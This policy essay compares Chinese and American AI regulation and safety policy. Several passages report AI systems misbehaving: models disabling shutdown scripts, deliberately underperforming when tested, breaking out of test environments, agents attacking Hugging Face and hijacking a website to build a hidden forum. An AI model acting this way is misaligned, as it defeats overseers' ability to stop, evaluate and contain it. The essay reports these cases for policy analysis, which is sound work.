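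Colville argues that safety loses when it conflicts with national ambition. The government's 2017 AI plan listed China's international standing first among AI's benefits, ahead of security and economic growth. Provincial governments have set safety aside before when Beijing demanded results, as they did with environmental rules during the boom of the 1990s and 2000s, and Beijing now demands rapid adoption of AI. He also cites a Hello Auto test car that ran over two pedestrians in Hunan, although China already had standards for self-driving vehicles. One accident is weak evidence, though, and driverless cars have hit people in America too.

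The release of open-weight models is a better example. Colville writes that Chinese companies and industry associations know criminals can download these models as easily as anyone else, but that the likely remedies would make the models less accessible, and open release is part of national strategy. He thought this made a reversal impossible. That now looks too strong. Thorbecke reports that by December 2026 Alibaba had kept the more powerful version of its flagship model closed and Zhipu was releasing the weights of a new model in stages, so companies can evidently restrict some releases without Beijing renouncing open models.

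Colville's comparison is also awkward for American advocates of regulation. If lightly regulated American companies have better safeguards than heavily regulated Chinese ones, the number of rules in a country is a poor measure of how safe its AI is. This somewhat weakens Carr's and Tse's lists, as well as the assumption that a country with few rules must have careless companies. An opponent of regulation could cite the comparison as a sign that American companies don't need rules, though a few jailbreaks can't show what those companies would have done under stricter law.

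In an earlier article, the China Media Project went further and described political control as a danger in its own right. It cited Benjamin Hilton, an AI safety strategist, who includes among AI's catastrophic risks the possibility that it will help authoritarian governments to "manipulate information flows and carefully shape public opinion". By that definition, meeting the requirements of a Chinese safety assessment could make a model more dangerous. To support its reading of the December 2024 safety pledge, the article noted that 10 of the 17 companies that signed had helped draft the official standards, which put political security first. But companies have to meet the government's standards whatever else they believe, so the fact that they helped draft them is weak evidence about their other safety work.

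Control also limits what outsiders can learn about Chinese public opinion. Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, attributes the quiet of that debate to "control, not consent". If that is right, the lack of visible protest shouldn't count as evidence that people in China are content with how companies and officials handle AI.

A contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* (2026) argues that China and the United States differ because each is treating AI much as it treated the internet. China built a large body of rules to manage its market and its information environment, for "both political repression and genuine social ills", while the United States mostly relied on companies, lawsuits and existing agencies. On this view, China has so many AI rules partly because its government is used to regulating this way, so their number is weaker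 evidence about its concern for AI safety than either reply implies. The contributor adds that China's generative AI rules are thoughtfully structured but mostly don't anticipate the technology's longer-term effects.

### Chinese rules as a political argument

Americans who want AI regulation have cited China's rules as a reason for it. When Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, announced plans in 2023 to regulate AI, he called China's efforts a "wake up call to the nation" and warned that America could not let its adversary "write the rules of the road". His argument resembles the race argument but reaches the opposite conclusion, since he feared that China would set the world's standards if America didn't regulate.

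Others have cited China's rules to answer the fear that regulation would make the United States fall behind. In an opinion piece on the Fox News site, written after Baidu launched its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023, the security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin argued that people who expected American rules to let China pull ahead had overlooked China's own strict rules. She thought China was slowing its own innovation, and described Ernie Bot as years behind. That part of her argument looks weaker now that Chinese models trail by months on some tests. By 2026 Matt Sheehan was arguing nearly the opposite, that China had regulated AI and still caught up.

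Public Citizen, an American consumer group, makes the more modest claim that the European Union and China show AI regulation is feasible. That claim holds even if Chinese officials care mostly about censorship, because a government's ability to make companies file information or assess a product before launch doesn't depend on what the assessors are looking for.

Campaigners against a race have drawn on Chinese statements as well as Chinese rules. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against developing superintelligence, gathers official remarks as evidence that China wants to coordinate. Because the memo collects promising signals, it will naturally leave out discouraging ones. The host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution recorded *Nathan Goes to China* just after spending two weeks there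 talking to researchers and company leaders. In the episode, he spends two and a half hours trying to rebut the "but China" reply, which he reckons ends about half of all American arguments over AI policy.

Sheehan (2023) warned in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* that foreigners tend either to dismiss China's rules or to use them as a political prop. Those who dismiss the rules argue that they are meaningless because the Party can ignore them whenever it likes. Sheehan cited Schumer's speech as an example of using them as a prop. He granted that both attitudes have some basis in reality, but said that people who adopt either one seldom read the rules, which change how Chinese companies build products and affect other countries when those products are exported.

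He also pointed out that regulators can reuse their tools. China created a registry for recommendation algorithms and later used it for synthetic media and generative AI, and similar tools could support censorship in one country and democratic oversight in another. This qualifies Lee's argument, because a government that has learned to inspect AI products for political reasons may find it easier to inspect them for catastrophic risks later, if it decides to.

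Beijing also uses its rules politically. In July 2026 Xi gave the keynote at the World AI Conference in Shanghai and announced an AI governance body of 29 countries, based in the city. Ruwitch (2026), in *Who should regulate global AI?*, called it a "big play to be the global leader". According to ChinaTechNews' *Who Gets to Write the Rules on AI?* (2026), a reposted magazine article, Xi's message was that China was ready to be "the adult in the room". The physicist Max Tegmark, who organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, reportedly said of the safety part of the speech, "I could have written that part." An American scholar at the conference lamented that "we've completely ceded the AI-governance agenda to China". The article nevertheless judged Chinese regulation inadequate, because it concentrates on harms to consumers, children and businesses and neglects frontier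 risks.

China has commercial and diplomatic reasons to look responsible. The China Media Project found that an expert commentary issued with an earlier version of China's safety framework said the framework would "gain international trust in safety and compliance" and so help Chinese AI expand abroad. In DigiChina's specialist forum *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China described the new body as a way to move developing countries onto Chinese technology. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group thought that safety had risen on Beijing's agenda because Chinese models were approaching the frontier, and that a country that wants to lead must engage with shared concerns. She left open whether the change was strategic or opportunistic.

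A seller who wants foreign customers to trust its products has a reason to make them safer and a reason to advertise safety they don't have, and it could be doing both.

### The questions in dispute

The race argument and the two replies to it differ on six questions of fact.

1. What does Chinese law require of AI developers, and how does that compare with American law? Tse and Carr say that China demands more. Lee and the China Media Project don't dispute the quantity, but say that political content comes first.
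2. Does Chinese government policy cover catastrophic risk? Carr cites the new safety framework as evidence that it does, while Lee thinks that the officials most worried about such risks have little power.
3. What do Chinese developers publish and commit to on safety? Amodei expects Chinese projects to run risks that American companies avoid, whereas Thorbecke sees the leading Chinese companies growing more serious.
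4. How do Chinese models behave in safety tests? Colville's puzzle disappears if they turn out to be about as hard to misuse as comparable American ones.
5. Would safety rules cost the United States its lead? The race argument assumes that they would, while Sheehan's reading of China's own record points the other way.
6. Would China match a Western slowdown? MIRI sees promising signs of willingness to coordinate, but if Lee is right about Beijing's priorities, the Party could tighten its control over AI without slowing down at all.

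## What Chinese law requires of AI developers, compared with American law

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must test it, file the results with the government and wait for approval. No American law requires such approval. The Chinese tests mostly cover what the chatbot says, while the newest American laws, in California, New York and Illinois, address disasters a model might cause. Tse and Carr are therefore right that China requires more before release, but it requires little that addresses the dangers Amodei has in mind.

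### China's binding rules

China has no general AI law. Beijing planned one but put it off after ChatGPT appeared, according to Singer and Sheehan (2025) in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*. Regulators have instead issued a series of narrow rules, each for one kind of product. In *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, Sheehan (2026) counts more than half a dozen binding national regulations and considers them the most extensive and burdensome in the world.

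The first took effect in March 2022 and covers recommendation algorithms, the software that decides what appears in a news feed or a stream of videos. Sheehan traces it to 2017, when the Party turned against ByteDance's news apps because their algorithms were setting the public agenda. Platforms must "uphold mainstream value orientations" and manually adjust their lists of trending topics to reflect government priorities. During the drafting process, officials added protections for workers because journalists and academics had documented the dangerous schedules that algorithms set for food-delivery riders. They also barred excessive price discrimination and gave users the right to turn recommendations off and to get an explanation when an algorithm has a major effect on their interests.

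The same regulation created the algorithm registry. Developers whose algorithms could sway public opinion or mobilise people must tell the government how and on which datasets they trained those algorithms, and must complete a self-assessment of *anquan*. The CAC then publishes a shortened version of the filing.

A second regulation, in force since January 2023, covers synthetic media such as deepfakes. Providers must label content that might mislead the public, register users under their real names and prompt them to get consent before they edit another person's face or voice. The regulation also forbids using the technology to make fake news. The CAC and two ministries finalised it on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and it was poorly suited to chatbots.

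The CAC therefore published a draft on generative AI in April 2023. It would have required developers to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of all their training data and outputs, which no chatbot developer could do. Singer and Sheehan describe an unusual amount of resistance. Chinese scholars held roundtables and published proposed amendments, and Baidu, which had just launched Ernie Bot to invited users, lobbied quietly. The final text, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, was published that July and took effect in August. It requires developers to take effective measures to improve their data, which they can do. Seven agencies signed it. The planning agency's signature came second, after the CAC's, and in the Chinese system the order of signatures indicates influence.

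Chinese regulators adopted rules on labelling AI-generated content in March 2025. Since that September, services have had to mark such content with both a visible notice and a tag in the file's metadata.

An amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026. It raises the fines for several offences and includes a general article on AI that commits the state to supporting research and strengthening the monitoring of risks. The year's other change, which alarmed the companies Samm Sacks visited, is the regulation of companion chatbots. The draft that the CAC published in December 2025 required providers to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use and to have a person take over the conversation if a user spoke of suicide. Sheehan sees a wider shift over two years, in which the government went from protecting its censorship system to also addressing other harms, including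 psychological damage and the loss of jobs to AI.

None of these rules was written mainly for frontier safety. Most of what the Chinese government has published on catastrophic risk is in voluntary frameworks.

### How a public chatbot gets approved

The Interim Measures apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. They exempt companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public there. A laboratory can therefore train a model of any size, and have its own engineers use it to build the next one, without filing anything under the measures. The measures also don't cover a chatbot that a Chinese company offers only abroad.

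For everyone else, the detailed requirements are in the Basic Safety Requirements, a technical document that CSET translated in draft. TC260, a standards committee associated with the CAC, issued the final version in February 2024, and it has since become a national standard. It is formally a recommendation, but regulators judge applications by it, so a company that wants approval has to meet it.

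1. The company samples each source of training data. If more than 5% of a source is illegal or harmful content, the company may not use that source.
2. Its staff read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items from the data they have collected, and at least 96% must be acceptable. Automated filters check at least a tenth of the whole, with a pass mark of 98%.
3. The company writes a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and puts at least 1,000 of them to the model. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
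4. The company tests refusals in both directions. The model must decline at least 95% of the questions that it ought to decline, and no more than 5% of those that it ought to answer.
5. The company sends its assessment, its test questions and its list of blocked keywords to the provincial office of the CAC, which runs tests of its own and passes the file to Beijing. If the national office approves, the service goes on a public list.

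The second half of the refusal test requires a chatbot to answer ordinary questions on subjects such as Chinese history. A company therefore cannot pass by making its chatbot decline every question on such a subject, even though that would keep it from saying anything forbidden.

With a pass mark of 90%, a model can give unacceptable answers to 100 out of 1,000 questions and still pass, and the company writes those questions itself. The regulator's own tests are harder because the company can't see them in advance.

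The standard's list of 31 risks starts with incitement to subvert state power and other political offences. The standard sets no passing score for a model's ability to break into computer networks, or for how the model behaves when someone tries to shut it down.

The wait depends a good deal on when a company applied. According to Sheehan, some of the first applicants waited several months, and other companies read the requirements and gave up on public chatbots in favour of industrial uses. Approval later became routine. Singer and Sheehan report that companies filed 64 generative AI services in 2023 and 238 in 2024, and the CAC's running total had reached 346 by the end of March 2025. Products that only call an already approved model go through a simpler registration, so the total understates how many Chinese apps contain a chatbot.

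### What American law requires

The US federal government asks AI developers to do a good deal voluntarily but requires very little of them. It relies mainly on the executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026, printed in full in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic espionage and the defence of military networks, is to measure how good AI models are at cyber operations and decide which of them count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask the agency whether its model is one. If it is, the developer may choose to give the government access to it for up to thirty days.

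Sheehan and others describe this as thirty days of testing before a model's public release, but the order places the thirty days before the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The government's testing may therefore come well before any public launch. The whole arrangement is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in the relevant section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for a new model.

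The order is also narrow in subject. The benchmark measures cyber capabilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at designing pathogens might not qualify. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, lists other possible gaps. Major developers could decline to take part, the criteria could be too narrow, or thirty days could be too short to find the risks.

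The benchmark is classified, and Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that the White House had no plans to publish the testing framework and would share it only with companies that might take part. The public therefore can't find out how good at hacking an American model must be to draw the NSA's attention, whereas the score that a Chinese chatbot needs on questions about subverting the state is public.

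The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. These agreements are also voluntary. The June 2026 ban on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 was mandatory and, according to CSIS, barred anyone who was not an American citizen from using either model. So the federal government can block a model if it is worried enough, but it has no standing procedure that would let developers know beforehand what would trigger a block.

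The accord between the White House and AI developers came on 29 September 2026. Trump posted the two-page text on Truth Social with the signatures of leaders from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

- Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and makes sure that they don't hack into systems in unintended ways.
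- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them.

On paper, this accord addresses frontier safety more directly than anything in China's binding rules. It covers training as well as release, and models that act against their makers' intentions. But companies that break it face no stated consequence. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no enforcement mechanism; it was Trump who called the commitments "morally binding". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, add that Trump promised to name someone to oversee the agreement and suggested a committee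 of about ten people. They also quote a sentence from the accord that allows for later legislation: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations."

Congress hasn't done so. That leaves the states, three of which have passed laws on frontier models.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, came first. Governor Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after he vetoed the stricter SB 1047, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Center Forward (2026), an American policy group, summarises its main duties as published risk assessments and safety disclosures, incident reports, and protection for employees who report concerns. The heaviest duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which only the largest training runs reach. They must publish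 and follow a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk.

The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* gives the law's threshold for a catastrophe as serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage. The law also covers a model that evades the control of its developer or user.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with a law that also takes effect on 1 January 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, says the law is the first in the country to mandate independent safety audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the audits are annual and begin in January 2028.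 The Illinois Senate Democrats, whose members sponsored the law, say that companies must publish redacted versions of the audit reports, and that the deadline for reporting an incident falls from 72 hours to 24 if lives are in imminent danger.

These laws mostly require what the better companies already do. CSIS compared nine American and international frameworks and found that the strictest American proposals failed, while "more modest approaches that mirror industrial practice have become law". None of the newer state bills kept SB 1047's requirement that a developer be able to shut a model down completely. Legislators added outside evaluation to both SB 53 and the RAISE Act at some stage but later removed it, so a developer in California only has to disclose whether it used any. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes this as choosing transparency and disclosure over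 control or restrictions on capability. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, calls this the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

The state laws may not last. A December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national law that would override them.

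### One model, two launches

Suppose a company large enough to fall under California's strictest rules for AI developers trains a new frontier model that is fluent in Chinese and English and unusually good at finding flaws in software. Its engineers use the model for four months before the company launches it as a chatbot in Shanghai and San Francisco.

During the four months in-house, the period that worries Amodei most, California's law applies but China's Interim Measures don't. The company's published framework must address catastrophic risks from internal use. Every three months, unless it agrees to another schedule, the company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of those risks.

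As the launch approaches, the positions reverse.

| | Shanghai | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| Filed | Safety assessment, test questions, blocked keywords and details of the algorithm, all with the CAC | Summaries of risk assessments for internal use, with the Office of Emergency Services |
| Tested | Training data, answers and refusals, against fixed pass marks; the CAC tests again | Catastrophic risks, by methods and thresholds that the company chooses |
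| Published | A short public version of the filing | The safety framework, and a report on the model with a summary of its risk assessments |
| Approved | By the CAC, before launch | By nobody |

The Californian report can be part of a system card, which the leading American companies already publish. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that Illinois explicitly allows this. A company that also chooses to use the federal programme shows the model to the NSA and gives the government access to it for up to thirty days. A company that has signed the accord has promised an outside audit of its controls.

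Suppose a model gives acceptable answers to only 85% of the Chinese test questions because it is too frank about the Party's history. The company can't launch the model in Shanghai until it has retrained or filtered it. California's law doesn't restrict such answers.

In the other version, the model's answers are politically acceptable, but it can break into hospital networks without help. It could pass every test in the Chinese standard. In California, the company would have to assess the danger under its own framework and publish a summary of its findings. If the framework allowed the release, California law would not stop it. The federal government might stop it with export controls, as it did in June.

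After the launch, the Chinese service must label what it generates and remove any illegal content it finds. The Californian service must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

### What "heavier" measures

China is clearly stricter about what a company must do before the public can use its product. Sheehan calls China's vetting of data and models "far more burdensome" than anything in either version of Trump's order. American state laws don't change that, since they require documents but not approval.

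China's rules also cover more than America's, though the gap is smaller than a list of AI regulations suggests. Beijing has written rules on delivery riders' schedules, online prices, deepfakes and companion chatbots. American states have legislated on some of the same things. California, for instance, requires large providers to build disclosures into AI-generated media, and Duball notes that state legislatures are concentrating on chatbots and automated decisions about people. Counting only federal AI laws understates American regulation because it leaves out state laws and the lawsuits on which Americans rely for much of their consumer protection.

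Penalties are harder to rank. Illinois and New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and California can fine it up to $1 million per violation. These are small sums for companies that spend billions on training. The Interim Measures set no fines of their own but refer to other statutes, including the Cybersecurity Law, which now allows fines of up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) in the gravest cases. The maximum fines are therefore of the same order in both countries. But the CAC can also suspend a service or withhold approval for it, which would cost a company with mostly Chinese customers far more than any of the fines.

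American state laws, however, address catastrophe more directly than Chinese law does. California, New York and Illinois define it, name the kinds of harm it includes and require the largest developers to plan for them, while China's binding rules have no equivalent provisions. According to CSIS, all of the American state bills it examined cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and serious crimes that a model commits with little human control, and most also cover loss of control.

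### Whether China enforces its rules

Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, thinks foreigners have been too impressed by how restrictive the Chinese rules look. In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, first circulated in 2024, she argues that the generative AI measures and various local AI laws offer the Chinese public little protection. She says their main effect is to signal that Beijing wants the industry to grow and to help officials, companies and investors coordinate. She calls the approach strategically lenient. It may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones, but she warns that regulation could lag behind the technology until there is an accident, or even a disaster.

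The history of the 2023 measures is good evidence for Zhang's view. Between April and July the regulators dropped the impossible standard of truthfulness and the draft's own fines, which were only 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. They also added the exemption for research and internal use. Singer and Sheehan, who don't share all of Zhang's conclusions, say that the government was willing to give up some control in this period because it was frightened by ChatGPT and a weak economy. They also say that many provisions of the earlier algorithm rules were too vague to enforce. An inspector would probably struggle to prove, for example, that a video app had failed to "actively transmit positive energy".

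The rise in approvals after 2023 might mean that the CAC lowered its standards, that companies had learned how to pass, or that more of them applied. Singer and Sheehan read it as a sign that the government had grown confident it could control what chatbots say. They add that the government might also worry less than it did at first, because a forbidden remark about Tiananmen can reach millions of people on social media, but a chatbot's remark reaches one user at a time. Sheehan also says that years of meetings with companies taught regulators enough about the technology to make enforcement "far more streamlined and reasonable", which doesn't necessarily mean it became laxer.

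Other evidence fits Zhang's argument less well. The rule kept early applicants waiting for months and drove some companies out of the chatbot business, so it was more than a signal. The removal of more than 3,500 products, which Tse cited, came from a campaign that the CAC began in April 2025. Its first phase targeted AI services that had skipped the required filing, apps that undress people in photographs, and tools that clone a person's face or voice without permission. Acting against the last two protects ordinary people more than Zhang's account of 2023 would suggest. The withdrawal of AI agents from app stores, which Samm Sacks reported, is also evidence against leniency.

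Her argument seems strongest on the duties that would have burdened the industry most, such as guaranteeing that outputs are true. It is weakest on political content and market access, where the state checks products before launch and can withhold approval. This leniency doesn't mean that officials ignore AI, but it does mean that a long list of Chinese regulations overstates how much companies have had to change.

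Chinese officials also have powers that are not in any AI regulation. During the crackdown on technology companies that began in 2020, they fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices and stopped the stock-market listing of its affiliate Ant Group at the last minute. After DeepSeek's success in early 2025, according to reports that Singer and Sheehan cite, authorities in Zhejiang province began screening investors before they could meet the company's leaders, and some employees surrendered their passports. Although none of these actions were about making models safe, they show that Beijing could impose frontier-safety duties on a developer very quickly, with or without a statute, and that the leniency Zhang describes could end at short notice. Singer and Sheehan argue that the Party has tended to tighten control when it feels technologically strong and to relax it when it feels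 weak.

American enforcement has less of a record to judge. By December 2026 only California's law was in force, and it was eleven months old. The first audits under the Illinois law are more than a year away. The accord relies on the companies that signed it, and Mascellino points out that three of the six, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, had already disclosed cases in which models got out of their test environments. Duball reports that on the day of the signing, The New York Times described company emails in which OpenAI executives had asked for faster model testing months before the attack on Hugging Face. The newspaper also described staff concerns about security that went unheeded.

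Private lawsuits may test American developers' duties before regulators do. Plaintiffs in a San Francisco class action over the Hugging Face attack allege that OpenAI broke California's law against unauthorised computer access. They argue that the company can't excuse itself by saying its agents acted on their own.

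## Whether Chinese government policy covers catastrophic risk

Chinese policy does cover catastrophic risk, but mostly in documents that developers don't have to follow. The most detailed is the AI Safety Governance Framework, now in its third version, which discusses models that resist being shut down and AI that improves itself faster than people can follow. The claim that China ignores AI safety is therefore wrong if it means that the state hasn't noticed such dangers, but closer to the truth if it means that the state has done little to make companies prevent them.

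### Three versions of the safety framework

TC260, the standards committee that wrote the test for public chatbots, has published a version of the AI Safety Governance Framework each September since 2024, under the CAC's guidance. SESEC, a European project that tracks Chinese standards, reports in *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) that the framework was originally meant to carry out China's Global AI Governance Initiative and promote "consensus and coordinated efforts" among governments, companies and researchers.

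The first version already covered loss of control. It said that future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The 2025 version added that a sudden leap in intelligence might come first, and introduced a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the CAC's website said this principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, saw growing concern in the 2025 version about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models.

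Those passages were about a future that might never come, but TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) also describes things that models have already done. It says that a model pursuing a goal may take system permissions without authorisation, get round safeguards, deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. A box gives examples from industry reports. Some models kept working after users told them to stop, by altering or disabling the shutdown script. Others noticed they were being tested and deliberately did worse. Others broke out of an isolated test environment to improve their scores and entered real systems outside it. The last example closely resembles the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, though the box names no company.

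A section on cyberattacks goes further, describing an agent that has a legitimate task but forms the intention on its own to attack a computer system. It says that in a severe case this could cause a large incident without warning. The preface says that AI has begun to improve itself recursively, and that people should watch whether the speed and direction of its development escape their foresight and control. This concern is very close to the first reason Amodei gave, in the same week, for slowing down.

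TC260 draws a milder conclusion. It asks for attention and vigilance, and its statement of principles calls promoting AI innovation the "first priority". On catastrophic risk, the principles commit China to actively studying norms that countries could agree on, but they don't set any.

The framework has also covered biological misuse since 2024, when the drafters warned that AI could make it much easier for people without expert training to design and obtain nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. In 2025 they added that this might happen because training data contains basic knowledge about such weapons, and a model that can also look things up may fill in the rest. The third version still covers the subject, as Carr noted. Scholars close to policy share the worry. In March 2026 Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy published a report on the misuse of frontier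 AI by terrorists and criminal networks, after discussing the problem with the Brookings Institution in Munich. One chapter is about whether China and the United States could curb such misuse. This fits Amodei's remark that the two countries could probably agree on biological weapons.

### Guidance, law and plans

The framework is guidance. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, told the state broadcaster CCTV in September 2026 that it is not mandatory but gives regulators a standard for assessing companies. Wen added that companies following it will earn more trust from their customers.

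Guidance has become binding in practice before, as the test for public chatbots is also formally a recommendation. But that test gets its force from the approval system. To make it cover loss of control, regulators would have to add a pass mark for shutdown resistance, and they may not yet be able to check the answers. In an unusually frank admission for state television, Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology centre said in CCTV's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that China urgently needed regular professional testing of safety guardrails, poisoned training data and hidden backdoors in open-source components.

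Beijing has several other instruments that bear on catastrophic risk, and they differ a good deal in force.

| Instrument | Force | What it does about catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework 3.0 | Advisory | Describes loss of control, autonomous cyberattacks and weapons misuse, and suggests countermeasures |
| Guidelines on AI agents, May 2026 | Advisory | Tell developers to get better at detecting, blocking and undoing improper actions by agents |
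| Ethics review measures, 2023 | Binding | Require outside experts to review research on some highly autonomous systems |
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 | Binding | Tells the state to strengthen risk monitoring and supervision |
| National emergency plan | Binding on officials | Lists AI safety among the emergencies to prepare for |
| General AI law | Planned | Not yet drafted in public |

The binding items contain the least about frontier risk. Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law, as Zou Xuegeng (2026) quotes it in Guangming Daily, is addressed to the state and sets no test that developers must pass. The ethics measures apply to developers during research instead of at launch, but they were written for science in general and rely heavily on each institution's own ethics committee. An emergency plan helps mainly after something has gone wrong.

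The agent guidelines come closer to Amodei's concerns. According to The Straits Times, the CAC and other agencies listed "operational loss of control" among the risks and said that users should keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions. 未来网's *AI越“聪明”，网络安全越要“在线* (2026) mentions a separate 2026 document that sets out ethical guidelines for AI applications.

A general AI law could change this. Sun Xiaobo, the senior foreign ministry official for AI, told a United Nations meeting in August 2026 that China was speeding up research into broader legislation. Sun promised only that China would study a law, and the government has postponed one before. Writing in People's Daily on 1 December, Zhang Hongshi (2026) still said that China has to establish risk management over the whole life cycle of AI. Zhang, who heads a provincial academy of social sciences and doesn't speak for the people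 who would draft the rules, wants safety requirements to run from a model's development and testing through to its retirement, with close monitoring and human backup for high-risk systems. Such rules could cover the months when a company uses a model only in-house, which the Interim Measures exempt.

China also has a counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, CnAISDA, a network of existing research bodies. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, written soon after the framework's 2025 version came out, predicted that the World AI Cooperation Organization would replace CnAISDA as China's main body for AI safety governance. The prediction looks reasonable, because the framework's third version names that organisation as a platform for international cooperation. If it comes true, China will be offering a diplomatic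 body as the partner for Britain's institute, which tests models itself.

### The Minister of State Security's six risks

Chen Yixin, who runs the country's most powerful security ministry, published his essay on AI in the magazine *China Cyberspace* on 13 September 2026, the day before TC260 released the new framework. The financial news service Gelonghui (2026) set out his six categories in order:

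1. **Political security.** More than 500 million people in China use AI products, and hostile forces can now produce fakes and rumours cheaply and in bulk.
2. **Cyberattacks.** American models such as Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber have made it far easier to find flaws in software and chain them into an attack, which endangers China's critical infrastructure.
3. **Espionage and leaks.** Foreign spies use AI to collect Chinese data, and Chinese users hand over more by typing sensitive information into foreign products. Outsiders can also take over open-source agents such as the one nicknamed "lobster".
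4. **Technological monopoly.** Some countries use export controls, blacklists and closed models to hold others back.
5. **Social governance.** Opaque algorithms can amplify bias, nobody is sure who answers for an automated decision, and the law lags behind.
6. **War.** AI has gone from a supporting part to a key one on the battlefield, as in the conflict between Iran and the United States and Israel.

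None of the six categories is about biological weapons or a system that escapes its makers' control. The second involves the same capabilities that alarm Western safety researchers, but the danger Chen describes is a foreign state or group using them against China. The fourth isn't a danger of AI in the usual sense, since it would disappear if Washington allowed the chip sales that Amodei opposes.

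Chen's job partly explains this. A minister responsible for catching spies will naturally write about enemies, and an American counterpart might produce a similar list. The ministry is also aware that AI can act on its own. Four days after the essay appeared, China News Service's *AI“劫持”网站并偷建“地下论坛” 国安部披露细节* (2026) reported that the ministry had released details of AI agents that hijacked a website and secretly built an "underground forum" there. Still, if Chen thought loss of control was among the greatest dangers of AI, he would probably have included it in his list of six.

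China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that Chen wants a comprehensive system for preventing and controlling AI risks to be set up soon. *PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026) translates the opening pages of Chen's essay, in which he calls innovation "the primary driving force" and security "the baseline requirement", and says that the state must treat AI as a strategic industry.

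The measures Lee found in the essay include home-grown technology and better monitoring. Home-grown technology is a sensible response to foreign spies and export controls, but it does nothing about loss of control, since a Chinese model can escape as easily as an American one. Better monitoring could help with both if it covers what models do as well as what people post.

### What Xi Jinping means by control

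Xi has been more explicit than his minister. In his July 2026 speech in Shanghai, he called for close attention to the risks that arise within AI and those that follow from its use. He said that handling them requires laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and that AI must always remain under human control. People's Daily also quoted him asking how humans should live with machines once machines begin to think.

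The framework that TC260 released two months after Xi's speech repeats his sentence about human control almost word for word in its principle on preventing loss of control. In the preface, TC260 promises to look for answers to the "questions of the era", apparently the ones Xi had asked. In the Chinese system, a phrase from the top leader gives everyone below him permission to work on a subject and puts some pressure on them to be seen doing so. But the principle was already in the 2025 version, ten months before the speech, so Xi did not introduce the idea to the people who write the standards. Xinhua (2026) traces the language of control back further, to the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, which called for AI to become safer, more reliable, more controllable and fairer.

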